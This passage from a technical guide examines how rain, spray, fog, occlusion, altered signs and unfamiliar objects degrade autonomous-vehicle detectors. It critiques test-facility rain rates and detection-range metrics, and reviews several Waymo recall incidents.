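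If rain or spray returns a stronger echo than the pedestrian behind it, a lidar that keeps only the strongest echo of each pulse records a point in mid-air and loses the point on the pedestrian. Many lidars can record two or more echoes per pulse, which helps if the detector uses the later ones. Software can also filter out isolated points, but this may delete a distant pedestrian who appears as only a few scattered points. A rain test should therefore count the false points in a stretch of empty air, and also count the points on a pedestrian dummy with the filter on and off.

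### Water on the windscreen and spray from the road

Besides weakening signals in the air, rain leaves a film of water on the sensor, as Cowan and Stowe point out in *Investigation of ADAS/ADS Sensor and System Response to Rainfall Rate* (2024). A stationary test produces far too little of this film, because rain that falls straight down hardly wets a vertical sensor cover on a parked van. At 50 km/h the van moves forward at 14 metres per second while 2 mm drops fall at 6.5, so each square metre of the cover collects about twice as much water as a square metre of road. The airflow carries some of the smallest drops around the van, but the cover still gets much wetter than when the van is parked.

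Wipers clear the van's camera only briefly. With the wipers making one stroke per second, the van travels 14 metres between strokes. A tester who logs the wiper's position with every frame can check whether missed detections cluster just before a stroke. The lidar on the roof and the radar in the bumper have no wipers, so a film of water can stay on both covers.

Spray needs its own test because the rain rate alone does not determine how much there is. Tyres lift water from the road as a mixture of coarse drops and fine mist, and the amount depends on the water depth, the speed, the tyres and the mudguards. A lorry tyre 30 cm wide rolling through 1 mm of water at 50 km/h displaces about 4 litres per second. In rain of 50 mm/h, about half a litre per second falls on the 10 metres of lane behind the lorry. If only an eighth of the displaced water rises as spray, a single tyre puts as much water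 into the air above that stretch as the rain does. Much of the spray is small drops, which intercept more light per litre than raindrops.

The spray cloud moves with the lorry, so a lidar may report it as a solid object and a tracker may follow it. The cloud can also hide a pedestrian who steps out after the lorry has passed. Spray continues after the rain stops, when the van's rain sensor reads zero.

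To test a detector in spray, a tester can flood a long strip of track to a measured depth and have a lorry drive ahead of the test vehicle at a fixed speed and distance, with a dummy at the edge of the lane. The runs must take place when it isn't raining, so that rain doesn't affect the result.

### How fog and snow differ

Fog droplets are so small that they hardly fall, so testers describe fog by visibility, which is roughly 3/β, rather than by rain rate. At a visibility of 50 metres, β is 0.06, and only 9 per cent of the light from a pedestrian 40 metres away arrives unscattered. The heavy shower with a β of 0.01 corresponds to a visibility of 300 metres. Fog therefore interferes mainly by scattering light in the air, and it leaves less water on the cover than driving rain.

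Snowflakes are larger than raindrops and fall at only about 1 metre per second, so more of them are in the air at once for the same amount of water per hour. They reflect laser light well and produce many false points. Snow also settles on sensors, road markings and people's clothes, and it affects radar most when it is wet.

### Cars in artificial rain, 2021 and 2023

The American Automobile Association's *Effect of Environmental Factors on ADAS Sensor Performance* (2021) describes an early test of complete cars. Researchers exposed four model-year 2020 crossovers, from Buick, Hyundai, Toyota and Volkswagen, to simulated rain on a closed course. In 69 per cent of the lane-keeping runs, the car crossed the lane marker. In the braking tests, cars hit a stationary dummy car in 17 per cent of runs at 40 km/h and 33 per cent at 56 km/h.

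AAA also stamped a pattern of insects and dirt onto the windscreens, and none of those runs ended in a collision. This fits the earlier example of a fly on the windscreen, but it does not show that dirt in general is less dangerous than rain. The cars and their software are also several generations old. The rise in collisions with speed is still useful to know, because a tester who had stopped at 40 km/h would have seen half as many.

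Li and colleagues tested individual sensors on a moving car at the DigiTrans rain plant in St. Valentin, Austria. The plant is 100 metres long and 6 metres wide, which matches the wetted area of 600 square metres given in *The Rain Test Domain*. They drove seven manoeuvres, such as following a car or meeting one that cuts in, at two speeds and with three repeats. By day, they tested on a dry road, on a wet road without rain, and in rain of 25 and 100 mm/h. At night, with good artificial lighting, they tested on a dry road and in rain of 25 mm/h.

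The car carried a camera that reports objects, a radar and a 16-beam lidar. Li and colleagues compared the sideways position that each sensor reported for other vehicles with the position from a reference system. The table gives the width, in metres, of the range that contains the middle half of the errors.

| Condition | Camera | Radar | Lidar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day, dry | 0.154 | 0.334 | 0.222 |
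| Day, wet road | 0.154 | 0.311 | 0.189 |
| Day, 25 mm/h | 0.201 | 0.350 | 0.253 |
| Day, 100 mm/h | 0.238 | 0.359 | 0.378 |
| Night, dry | 0.140 | 0.320 | 0.172 |
| Night, 25 mm/h | 0.171 | 0.328 | 0.248 |

From a dry day to the heaviest rain, the spread grew by 70 per cent for the lidar, 55 per cent for the camera and 7 per cent for the radar. The radar was the steadiest sensor but the least accurate in average sideways position, with errors of about half a metre in every condition.

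The camera's average error is harder to interpret. It was 2 cm on a dry day, 1 cm in moderate rain and 11 cm on a wet road without rain. Li and colleagues attribute the last figure to reflections and glare. They define the error as the measured value minus the reference, so errors to the left and right can cancel, and an average near zero can hide large individual errors. The spread is a safer guide, but it misses the extreme errors. These increased from 140 by day to 217 at night on the dry road, and from 173 to 265 in moderate rain, although the lighting at night was good and the middle half of the errors lay closer together than by day.

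These results probably understate the harm. A vehicle that a sensor fails to report has no position error to measure, so the comparison excludes it. The reference system was on the roof of the same car, exposed to the same rain. Li and colleagues had checked it against satellite positioning, but a reference outside the rain would have been more convincing. The plant was also too short to show how rain reduces range, so their range figures combine all conditions.

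### What a rain rate leaves out

A result at 25 or 100 mm/h is useful only if someone else can reproduce the rain. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements by the ROADVIEW project at CARISSMA's outdoor rain plant in Germany and the PAVIN fog and rain platform in France.

| Facility | Setting (mm/h) | Measured (mm/h) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
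| CARISSMA | 10 | 8.7 | −13% |
| CARISSMA | 25 | 17.4 | −30% |
| CARISSMA | 50 | 31.2 | −38% |
| PAVIN | 17 | 19 | +12% |
| PAVIN | 50 | 39 | −22% |
| PAVIN | 101 | 83 | −18% |
| PAVIN | 175 | 139 | −21% |

A detector that passed at CARISSMA's "50 mm/h" setting was therefore tested in about 31 mm/h of rain. The gap widens as the setting increases, so no single factor corrects it. The delivery van needs testing in rain of up to 20 mm/h. CARISSMA's 25 mm/h setting would produce less than that, so the tester would have to choose about 30 mm/h.

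Even a correct average can be misleading, because nozzles do not spread water evenly. Xia and colleagues measured the rain at 45 points under three nozzles, in an area 2.4 metres wide and 7.2 metres long. They used a laser disdrometer, which records the size and speed of each drop that crosses its beam. The setting was "drizzle" at every point, but the averages along five lengthwise lines ranged from 6.4 to 15.8 mm/h, which meteorologists would call moderate to heavy rain. Two neighbouring lines, roughly half a metre apart, averaged 11.3 and 6.4 mm/h. If the declared limit were 10 mm/h, the van would be outside its ODD on the first of these lines and inside it on the second.

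The drops also varied from point to point. At some points, larger drops fell faster, as in natural rain. At others, Xia and colleagues found many small, slow drops, perhaps because the nozzles broke the water up too finely. By the formula for β, such drops intercept far more light than natural rain at the same rainfall rate. Large drops from a low nozzle can land before they reach full speed. A 5 mm drop that starts from rest 5 metres above the ground lands at only about 83 per cent of its full speed.

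This may explain some odd lidar results. In one experiment that Xia and colleagues cite, the number of lidar points on a target fell as artificial rain increased from 20 mm/h, then partly recovered at 120 mm/h. The experimenters attributed the recovery to a change of nozzles, which altered the drops and the spray pattern. Calculations show that larger drops can produce a similar effect. β falls from 0.008 with 1 mm drops at 80 mm/h to 0.004 with 2 mm drops at 120 mm/h, so half as much light is lost per metre in 50% more rain. A tester who saw only the experiment's last two settings might conclude that the lidar copes better with heavier rain.

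In another experiment, the echoes weakened between 20 and 40 mm/h of rain, but the number of points hardly changed. Whether rain seems to matter can therefore depend on which measure a tester chooses.

A rain test should therefore record:

- the measured rain rate at several points along the line the vehicle drives, before and after the runs;
- the sizes and speeds of the drops at those points;
- the length of the rain field between sensor and object, since rain on the last 20 metres of a 60-metre view is a much milder test than rain on all 60;
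- the depth of water on the road, the wiper setting and the vehicle's speed.

The same measurements apply to indoor spray tests for farm machines. Testing in a hall sacrifices less realism for these machines than for cars. At 5 km/h, a vertical sensor cover collects about a fifth as much rain as the same area of ground, so a slow run in a short hall can wet it realistically. But a crop sprayer also produces its own mist, with drops a few tenths of a millimetre across. A test with rain-sized drops would make that mist seem more transparent than it is.

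### Describing a test path in three numbers

Xia and colleagues propose replacing the nominal rate with three numbers for each path a test vehicle might take: an equivalent rain rate, an uncertainty band around it, and a realism score.

They score realism by comparing the drops at each point of the path with natural rain of about the same rate, using more than 10,000 one-minute samples recorded over a year in Zhengzhou, China. Each sample is a grid of 32 drop sizes by 32 speeds. The comparison uses the structural similarity index, which Kumar and colleagues applied to dirty images, and a penalty for combinations of size and speed not found in the natural samples.

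The equivalent rain rate is an average that gives realistic points more weight:

*equivalent rate = sum of (realism × local rate) / sum of realism*

If one point has 10 mm/h and a realism of 0.6, and another has 20 mm/h and a realism of 0.2, the equivalent rate is 12.5 mm/h, while the plain average is 15 mm/h. Xia and colleagues base the uncertainty band on the variation in rain along the path. They widen it if the realism is low, and again if lidar readings of a dummy 20 metres away differ from those in natural rain. For natural rain, they use 728 recordings from *RainSense* (2025), a dataset from road intersections with measured rain rates.

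| Path | Plain average (mm/h) | Equivalent rate (mm/h) | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 11.0 | 8.40 ± 0.95 | 0.49 |
| II | 15.8 | 13.19 ± 1.75 | 0.23 |
| III | 15.2 | 13.03 ± 1.55 | 0.25 |
| IV | 11.3 | 11.54 ± 0.31 | 0.43 |
| V | 6.4 | 5.48 ± 0.87 | 0.69 |
| VI | 8.9 | 8.28 ± 0.34 | 0.46 |

They recommend Paths IV and VI. Path V has the most realistic drops, but the lidar recorded more points on the dummy there than it does in natural rain, which comparing the drops alone would not have shown.

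The published band of ±0.31 for Path IV gives the uncertainty in the average rain rate, not the range of rain that the vehicle meets. The local rates on that path have a standard deviation of about 1.9 mm/h. With nine measuring points, the ordinary standard error would be about 0.6 mm/h, so the published band looks too narrow, possibly because interpolated points count as extra measurements. The rain rate for Path VI is entirely interpolated from its neighbours.

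The method is also of little use yet for the heaviest rain. Xia and colleagues tried it at one facility and one setting, and their samples of natural rain stop at 20 mm/h. That range covers the van, but not a car that has to keep driving in a cloudburst. The check with the dummy uses one lidar at one distance and no object detector. Still, measuring where the rain falls before choosing a driving line takes little effort, and the difference between Paths IV and V shows that the choice of line can change a test's result.

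### Measuring how far a detector works in rain

Besides knowing the rain conditions, the tester needs a performance measure that includes distance. NPL/Met Office's *Proof of concept report*, from the UK's measurement institute and its weather service, links rainfall to a sensor's maximum range. *Perception Characteristics Distance* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) does something similar for detectors with a measure of the same name (PCD), which is a version of the reliable detection range.

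The SensorRainFall dataset has 1,231 images taken by the front camera of a car driven on the Virginia Smart Roads, where towers produce rain along more than 200 metres of track. The images show a red saloon car and a pedestrian dummy at distances from 4 to 250 metres, in clear daylight, in rain by day, in rain at night, and in rain at night under streetlights.

1. Take the most confident box with the right label in each image, and multiply its confidence by its IoU with the true box. An IoU of 0.8 and a confidence of 0.9 give a score of 0.72.
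2. Plot the scores against distance and fit a smooth curve, which gives the mean score at each distance.
3. Look for distances at which the scatter around the curve changes significantly, and divide the range there. Repeat this within each part until no further change appears.
4. Calculate the standard deviation in each part. Assuming a normal distribution, work out the probability at each distance that the score exceeds a chosen minimum.
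5. Find the greatest distance at which this probability is above a second chosen minimum.

As a formula, with *x* for distance and *y* for the score:

*PCD = max { x : P(y > y_min) > p_min }*

Suppose the mean score is 0.9 at 20 metres and falls by 0.01 per metre, with a standard deviation of 0.2 at every distance, and *y_min* is 0.5. At 50 metres the mean is 0.6, and the score has a 69 per cent chance of exceeding 0.5. At 60 metres the chance is 50 per cent. The PCD is 60 metres if *p_min* is 0.5, but 34 metres if *p_min* is 0.9.

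Jiang and colleagues also average the PCD over many pairs of thresholds. These are the averages, in metres, for five public detectors that they did not retrain for the track.

| Detector and object | Clear day | Rainy day | Rainy night | Rainy night, streetlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR, car | 104.9 | 57.2 | 3.8 | 4.8 |
| Grounding DINO, car | 92.7 | 86.6 | 29.6 | 34.3 |
| DyHead, car | 71.0 | 66.0 | 21.5 | 37.1 |
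| YOLOX, car | 73.1 | 52.4 | 23.8 | 32.2 |
| GLIP, car | 60.2 | 42.6 | 37.3 | 34.3 |
| Deformable DETR, pedestrian | 25.3 | 18.7 | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| Grounding DINO, pedestrian | 22.4 | 12.6 | 14.1 | 10.2 |
| DyHead, pedestrian | 22.4 | 20.8 | 10.1 | 5.5 |
| YOLOX, pedestrian | 13.5 | 8.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| GLIP, pedestrian | 27.4 | 34.5 | 24.2 | 13.6 |

For cars, Deformable DETR has the longest range on a clear day and by far the shortest on a rainy night. GLIP goes from last place to first, so choosing between the two by their clear-day results would mean picking the wrong one for a rainy night. The dataset has no clear nights, so it is unknown how much of Deformable DETR's loss of range is due to rain rather than darkness.

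Average precision (AP) alone would not have shown some of these differences. Grounding DINO's AP for pedestrians, averaged over IoU thresholds, rose from 7.1 on the clear day to 10.3 in the rain, while its average PCD fell from 22.4 to 12.6 metres. On the rainy night, DyHead had a slightly higher AP for cars than GLIP but a much shorter range.

GLIP's range for pedestrians was 7 metres longer in daytime rain than in clear weather. Rain is unlikely to have helped, so chance or some other difference between the recordings can probably shift the values in the table by several metres. The images come from sequences that show the same car and the same dummy, so they represent far fewer than 1,231 independent encounters. The dummy wore a plastic poncho in every run, which created a "halo" and made the dummy easier to see, so real pedestrians in dark, wet coats may be harder to detect.

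Streetlights increased the detection range for cars with four of the five detectors but reduced it for pedestrians with all five. The pedestrian results are too consistent to dismiss, but they come from one dummy in one place, so the position of the lamps may explain them.

A tester can use PCD for the van, with some changes. Only a PCD with stated thresholds should be compared with the stopping distance, because nothing in particular happens at a distance averaged over thresholds. Jiang and colleagues suggest low values, around 0.1 to 0.3, for both thresholds when the task is emergency braking for pedestrians. A low *y_min* is sensible because a car can act on a weak detection. Lowering *p_min*, however, lengthens the reported range only by accepting more failures. At 0.3, the detector may fall short of the required score in seven images out of ten. For a pedestrian in the van's path, *p_min*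 has to be close to 1. At 0.5, which Jiang and colleagues use in several examples, the standard deviation has no effect on PCD, because half the values in a normal distribution are above the mean.

The formula also takes the greatest distance that qualifies, even if the detector fails somewhere closer. If the detector finds the dummy reliably from 50 to 40 metres, loses it between 40 and 30 and finds it again below 30, the PCD is still 50 metres. The van's tester should instead use the greatest distance for which all shorter distances also qualify, in this case 30 metres.

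The rain rate for the table is also uncertain. *Perception Characteristics Distance* gives 64 mm/h for all the rainy recordings, citing Cowan and Stowe's report, but its supplement gives two nominal rates, 20 and 40 mm/h, and says a laser disdrometer verified them. The daytime results have only one "rainy" category, so a reader cannot tell which rate applies. With 1 mm drops, 81 per cent of the light from a car 100 metres away would get through at 20 mm/h, and 51 per cent at 64 mm/h. Until the rate is clear, nobody can plot these ranges against rain rate.

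## Hidden objects, damaged surroundings and unfamiliar equipment

The delivery van may drive into a chain across a car park entrance even if its camera records a sharp picture of the chain on a dry, overcast day. A cleaner lens would not help because the difficulty is in the scene, and the detector's errors depend on what is unusual about it.

| Difficulty | Examples | What a detector tends to do |
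|---|---|---|
| Object partly hidden | Pedestrian behind a parked car, sign behind a branch | Misses it, boxes only the visible part, or splits it in two |
| Surroundings changed | Defaced or fallen sign, dark traffic light, flood, rubble, hanging cable, worn markings | Misses thin or flat things, mislabels altered ones, and reports nothing where something has gone |
| Object unfamiliar or in an odd pose | Towed or overturned vehicle, excavator, combine harvester | Treats it as background, gives it the nearest familiar class, or reports its parts as separate objects |

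### Measuring how much is visible

The basic measure of occlusion is the visible fraction, which is the number of an object's pixels in the picture divided by the number it would have with nothing in front of it. A simulator can calculate this exactly by drawing the object with and without the obstacle. On a test track, testers can take two photographs from the same spot, one with the obstacle and one without. In ordinary road recordings, people must guess the outline of the hidden part, so steps in the visible fraction finer than about a quarter mean little. Dirt on the camera cover also hides part of the view, but it moves with the camera, whereas an obstacle in the scene hides more or less of the object as the vehicle approaches.

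Suppose a van with a camera is approaching a lorry stopped at the kerb. The lorry's side is 1.5 metres to the right of the camera's path. Four metres beyond the lorry, a pedestrian half a metre wide is waiting to cross, 2 metres to the right of that path. She stands still, but more of her comes into view as the van approaches.

| Distance from camera to pedestrian | Visible fraction |
|---|---|
| 28 m | 0% |
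| 20 m | 25% |
| 16 m | 50% |
| 12 m | 100% |

With the braking figures used for the muddy lens, the van needs 23 metres to stop from 50 km/h. At that distance, only about 13 per cent of her is visible. If the detector needs half of her to be visible, the van can stop when she steps out only if it passes the lorry at 40 km/h or less. If the detector needs only a quarter, the limit rises to 46 km/h. No detector can find her until the van is within 28 metres, so the test result has to include the van's speed.

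Hiding the same fraction of an object can also have different effects, depending on which part remains visible. Suppose a pedestrian is 20 metres away and a parked car hides her up to a height of 0.9 metres. If the software mistakes the bottom of the visible part for her feet, it will place her 50 metres away. The van may then brake too late, even though the detector has found her.

A tester must also decide whether the reference box surrounds the whole object or only the visible part. If a pedestrian's full box is 100 pixels high and the detector boxes only the upper 45, the IoU is 0.45, below the usual threshold. If a lorry behind a pole is 300 pixels wide and the detector reports one 140-pixel-wide box on each side of the pole, each box has an IoU of 0.47. The lorry then counts as one miss and two false detections, even though the van would brake for it.

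Detectors can also miss people in crowds. Many produce several boxes per object and delete any box that overlaps a higher-scoring one too much, a step called non-maximum suppression. When two pedestrians of the same size walk almost in line with the camera, their boxes may have an IoU of 0.6, and a detector that deletes above 0.5 will report only one person. Some newer detectors skip this step, and tests with only single dummies would not reveal the difference, so a tester should also include pairs of people.

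### When an object disappears after detection

In May 2026, a Waymo robotaxi reached a junction where a police officer was directing traffic. The car recognised the officer's signal to stop and obeyed it, according to *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, an account of the recall documents in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong. Passing vehicles then hid the officer. When the junction ahead cleared, the car drove on without permission and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind the obstruction.

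Waymo found that its software, after detecting an officer's command, did not reliably retain it while the officer was out of view. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo completed a software update on 6 November.

Testers can't find this fault with single images, even if many of them show half-hidden officers. They have to let the system detect the person, hide the person completely for, say, one, three and ten seconds, and check what the vehicle does during that time. The same test is needed for a pedestrian who disappears behind a bus.

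### A stop sign in 2,028 simulated scenes

*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), from the US standards institute NIST, combines bad weather with hidden and altered signs. In the CARLA simulator, a car drives towards a stop sign at a constant 30 miles per hour (48 km/h) while five public detectors process the camera images: YOLOv8, YOLOv9, two versions of DETR, and RT-DETR. All were trained on COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs.

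The first set of runs used three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction, with four arrangements around the sign, which makes 3⁵ × 4 = 972 scenes. A second set of 1,056 used more extreme weather and added trees, bushes, poles, graffiti and altered signs.

For each image, Vassilev and colleagues set any confidence below 0.20 to zero and then took the mean and the standard deviation of the five values. The mean had to reach 0.75 before the car came within its stopping distance, and then stay there. They calculated that distance as:

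*stopping distance (m) = speed × reaction time / 3.6 + speed² / (250 × friction)*

The speed is in km/h and the reaction time in seconds. The paper sets the distance on dry asphalt at 25.55 metres. Many scenes passed. The paper describes eight failures in detail but gives no overall failure rate. Among the weather settings, fog and the height of the sun had the greatest effect. The percentages in the table are simulator settings.

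| Run | Weather and light | Obstacle or alteration | Mean confidence at 25.55 m | Above 0.75 for good from about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 117 | Clear day | Parked ambulance | 0 | 13.5 m |
| 325 | Night, rain 67% | Parked ambulance | Near 0 | 12.5 m |
| 330 | Day, rain 67%, cloud 33% | Parked ambulance | 0.05 | 11–12 m |
| 689 | Night, cloud 67%, rain and fog 33% | Parked ambulance | Near 0 | 11–12 m |
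| 156 | Low sun, cloud and rain 100%, fog 57% | Tree | 0.70 | 8 m |
| 438 | Clear day | Altered sign | 0.40 | 8 m |
| 690 | Clear, sun at −10 degrees | Altered sign | 0.40 | 8 m |
| 842 | Low sun, fog 71% | Altered sign | 0.02 | 11–12 m |

Vassilev and colleagues conclude that bad weather and occlusion make each other worse, but the four ambulance runs only weakly support this. In clear weather the ambulance already delayed reliable detection to 13.5 metres, and rain, fog and darkness together reduced that distance by only about two metres more. The ambulance may have hidden most of the sign until the car was close, as the lorry hid the pedestrian. The published results don't include how much of the sign was visible at each distance, so a reader cannot tell how much of the delay was due to the blocked view rather than the detector.

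The "low", "moderate" and "high" levels of occlusion do not form a scale either. The "low" and "moderate" levels use ambulances in different positions. The "high" level uses a fire engine behind the sign, where it hides nothing but may make a red sign harder to pick out. This is a useful test of camouflage and should be named separately.

The altered sign is the more worrying result because detection failed in perfect weather. In run 438, the sign's contrast, texture and colour had changed. Mean confidence was about 0.65 at long range, fell to 0.15 at 31.5 metres, rose to 0.70 at 22.5 metres and fell again to 0.42 at 16.5 metres. A test at only one of these distances could therefore have given a mean as low as 0.15 or as high as 0.70. Run 690 is supposed to add severe sun glare, yet mean confidence at the stopping distance is the same. The stated sun height is also 10 degrees below the horizon,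 a setting used elsewhere for night, so this run is poor evidence about glare.

The pass mark is too lenient for rain because Vassilev and colleagues use the dry-road stopping distance of 25.55 metres for every scene. They calculate 50.7 metres for a slippery wet road with a friction coefficient of 0.25, and even with a coefficient of 0.5 the formula gives 32 metres. A stricter pass mark would not change the failures in the table, but some of the rainy scenes that passed might fail.

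In another respect, the pass mark may be too strict. If four detectors find the sign with a confidence of 0.93 and the fifth misses it, the mean is 0.744 and the scene fails. No car uses the average of these five detectors, so anyone using the method to choose a detector should look at the five curves separately.

Vassilev and colleagues also drove a real car towards a stop sign with a person standing in front of it. At 10 miles per hour, mean confidence passed 0.75 at about 28 metres, then dropped from 0.85 to 0.15 at about 10 metres. It recovered at 7 metres, just before the stopping distance of 6 metres. At 25 miles per hour, mean confidence stayed near zero until the stopping distance of 19 metres and reached 0.75 only at about 13 metres.

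The paper describes no matching drives without the person, so these two drives cannot show how much of the delay the person caused. But in the faster drive, the standard deviation was almost zero while all five detectors missed the sign. Agreement between detectors therefore does not prove that the road is clear, particularly when they were trained on the same photographs.

### Rare objects and the background class

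A conventional detector learns a fixed list of classes and treats everything else as background. If the training pictures contain unlabelled excavators, training teaches the detector to ignore them. Adding more such pictures will make this worse.

*CODA* (2022) tested detectors on 1,500 real driving scenes, each containing about four unusual objects. The objects, such as a dog crossing the street, came from more than 30 categories. Standard detectors trained on large driving datasets reached a mean average recall of at most 12.8 per cent. An "open-world" detector, designed to report objects outside its list of classes, also failed to identify the new objects reliably.

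Average recall usually means the share of objects found, averaged over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, so a score of 12.8 per cent does not mean that the car overlooks 87 per cent of strange objects. A detector that boxed every object with an IoU of 0.62 would pass only three of the ten thresholds and score 30 per cent, although a car could brake for all of them. *CODA* is still good evidence that a high score on cars and pedestrians does not carry over to rare objects, but the detectors are four years old, so it is out of date as a measure of current ones.

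More recent detectors, prompted with text, compare regions of the picture with a written description, so a user can ask for "overturned tanker" without retraining the detector. Grounding DINO and GLIP, two of the detectors in the 2025 rain tests on the Virginia Smart Roads, work this way. Those tests covered only a car and a pedestrian dummy, so they don't show whether text prompts help with rare objects. But Grounding DINO lost range in the rain too, so prompting doesn't remove the effect of the weather.

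Anyone testing a detector that takes text prompts has to fix the prompts before seeing the test scenes. If the tester types "overturned tanker" because one is in the picture, the detector gets a hint that it will not get on the road. A fair prompt list contains ordinary classes and a few general terms, such as "obstacle on road", and should be the same for every scene, including empty ones. These detectors are also often trained on vast collections of web pictures, so it may be impossible to confirm that a supposedly unseen object is new to them.

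### Why work zones keep causing failures

A work zone consists largely of familiar objects, such as cones, signs, lorries and people, but their arrangement makes it difficult to drive through. *ROADWork* (2024) is a dataset of images and video sequences of work zones from 18 US cities, with descriptions of each scene and a passable path estimated from the video. According to its paper, no two work zones are truly alike, and recognising the objects is not enough to drive through one. A detector may find every cone, and the car may still end up on the wrong side of the row. More than 700 people die in US work zones each year, so human drivers struggle with them too.

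On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars on freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction, according to a passage from the recall filing quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributes this to the cars wrongly prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". The first is a planning failure and the second a perception failure, but Waymo does not report in the filing how many cars had each.

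*Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026), a copy of the recall record, describes software that Waymo installed from 16 June, meant to detect construction zones and avoid entering them. Freeway service resumed in the summer. Tiền Phong reports that eight more cars failed to recognise lanes closed by cones, patrol cars or construction vehicles between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November, Waymo restricted where its cars could drive, but three more entered closed lanes on 9 November.

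California then banned the cars from its freeways. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* quotes the state's motor vehicle department as calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these closed-lane events. It stopped freeway driving across the US while it worked on a remedy.

This sequence shows the risk of testing a fix only on the scenes that prompted it. The June software may well have handled the Bay Area layouts from May. Testers need layouts that the fix's developers have not seen, with different cone spacing, vehicles and closure signs.

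### Detection, prediction or planning

In a crash with an unusual object, the car may have failed to detect the object, or it may have detected it but predicted its movement wrongly or chosen a bad response. These failures need different tests, and Waymo's recall filings with NHTSA are among the few public records that help to distinguish them. Waymo wrote the filings, so they are first-hand but not independent.

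On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so it lay across a turning lane and a traffic lane. A Waymo car hit the pickup, the tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later another Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both impacts were at low relative speed, and nobody was hurt. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) attributes the collisions to an incorrect prediction of the pickup's motion. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) gives the cause as a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the tow truck and the pickup.

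In this case, the detector might well have scored perfectly on a test that checks only boxes and classes. Suppose software assumes that a vehicle travels in the direction its body points, but the body is turned 20 degrees away from the actual direction of travel. At 10 metres per second, the predicted position will be off by almost 7 metres after two seconds. The test therefore has to record heading and predicted path, and include vehicles that do not move in the direction they point.

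**The software misjudged a utility pole, and the map was incomplete.** On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo car hit a wooden pole in a Phoenix alley while pulling over slowly. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists the conditions for such a collision: the perception system gave the pole a low "damage score" (presumably an estimate of how harmful a collision would be), the map had no hard road edge beside the pole, the pole was in the car's intended path, and there was nothing else nearby that the car would avoid. The system had detected the pole, so a test that checked only for detection would have passed. The fault would have shown up only in how the system assessed the pole.

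NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers between December 2022 and December 2024, none of which involved injuries. Waymo attributes them to how its system detected the object or how it responded, but does not say how many collisions had each cause.

A chain is hard to detect because it is thin. At 30 metres, a chain 1 cm thick covers about 0.02 degrees, less than the 0.03 degrees covered by one pixel of a camera that spreads 60 degrees over 1,920 pixels. If a lidar's beams are 0.2 degrees apart vertically, they are 10 cm apart at that distance, so a taut horizontal chain can lie between two of them. A hanging cable is hard to detect for the same reason, and it may hit the van's roof. A tester should therefore record the distance at which the detector first finds the chain. If that distance exceeds the stopping distance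 and the van still hits the chain, the fault is in the van's response to the detection.

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 miles per hour. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that the car detected water that might be impassable and drove on at reduced speed. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the flood, in San Antonio, swept the car away. The failure was in planning, so measuring how early a vehicle recognises a flood, as the van's list of conditions requires, would not have exposed it. The test has to continue until the vehicle stops or turns round, and it has to include shallow puddles so that stopping at every patch of water does not count as success.

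As an interim remedy, Waymo kept its cars away from places and times with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. This narrows the ODD but doesn't improve how the cars respond to a flood, and a flood can appear where no forecast or map predicts one.

**The fallback failed under load during a power cut.** On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of several cars standing in the street with their hazard lights flashing. According to a photo caption in the article, a car could not detect the traffic lights.

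Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives a different explanation. The cars are designed to treat dark signals as four-way stops, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that Saturday. But they sometimes request confirmation before proceeding, and so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed and some cars waited too long. On this account, the cars detected the dark signals, and the delays came from the confirmation process. The 7,000 crossings make a general failure to detect dark signals unlikely, though they don't rule out failures in individual cars.

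Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, adds that some robotaxis blocked others, which is hard to resolve if remote helpers treat each car separately. Testing one van at one dark junction will not reveal either problem, but a fleet operator can simulate the requests for help. If 100 vans each send a request every five minutes and each request takes 30 seconds to answer, ten helpers will be busy without a pause. If the vans send requests twice as often, the queue for those ten helpers will grow for as long as the power cut lasts.

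### Extended operating conditions in radar recognition

Researchers in military radar recognition have long tested familiar and unfamiliar conditions separately. In the 1990s US programme MSTAR, they trained software on radar images of vehicles such as the T-72 tank, then tested it under "standard operating conditions" on similar vehicles seen from nearly the same angle as in training. "Extended operating conditions" covered larger changes, such as a much steeper view, a turned turret, a partly hidden vehicle, or a variant such as another T-72 with extra equipment. Researchers also showed the software confusers, which were look-alike vehicles from outside its list that it was supposed to reject. Testers of object detectors for road vehicles can use this scheme almost unchanged. For them, an excavator with a different attachment is a variant, and a roadside advertisement with a life-size picture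 of a pedestrian is a confuser.

### A test with held-out objects

To test unfamiliar objects, the developer has to keep whole types of object out of the training data. Splitting a thousand pictures of excavators at random between the training and test sets means testing the detector on a type it has already seen. Instead, the developer should remove every training picture that contains an excavator or a similar machine, such as a wheel loader. If the developer deletes only the labels, the detector will learn to treat these machines as background.

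A buyer usually cannot retrain the detector and has to ask the supplier which types of equipment were in the training data. If the supplier won't say, the tester can build unusual combinations, such as a trailer carrying an upside-down boat. These may still resemble something in the training data, so the result is weaker evidence of how the detector handles unfamiliar equipment.

For the van, the test could use these factors:

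| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
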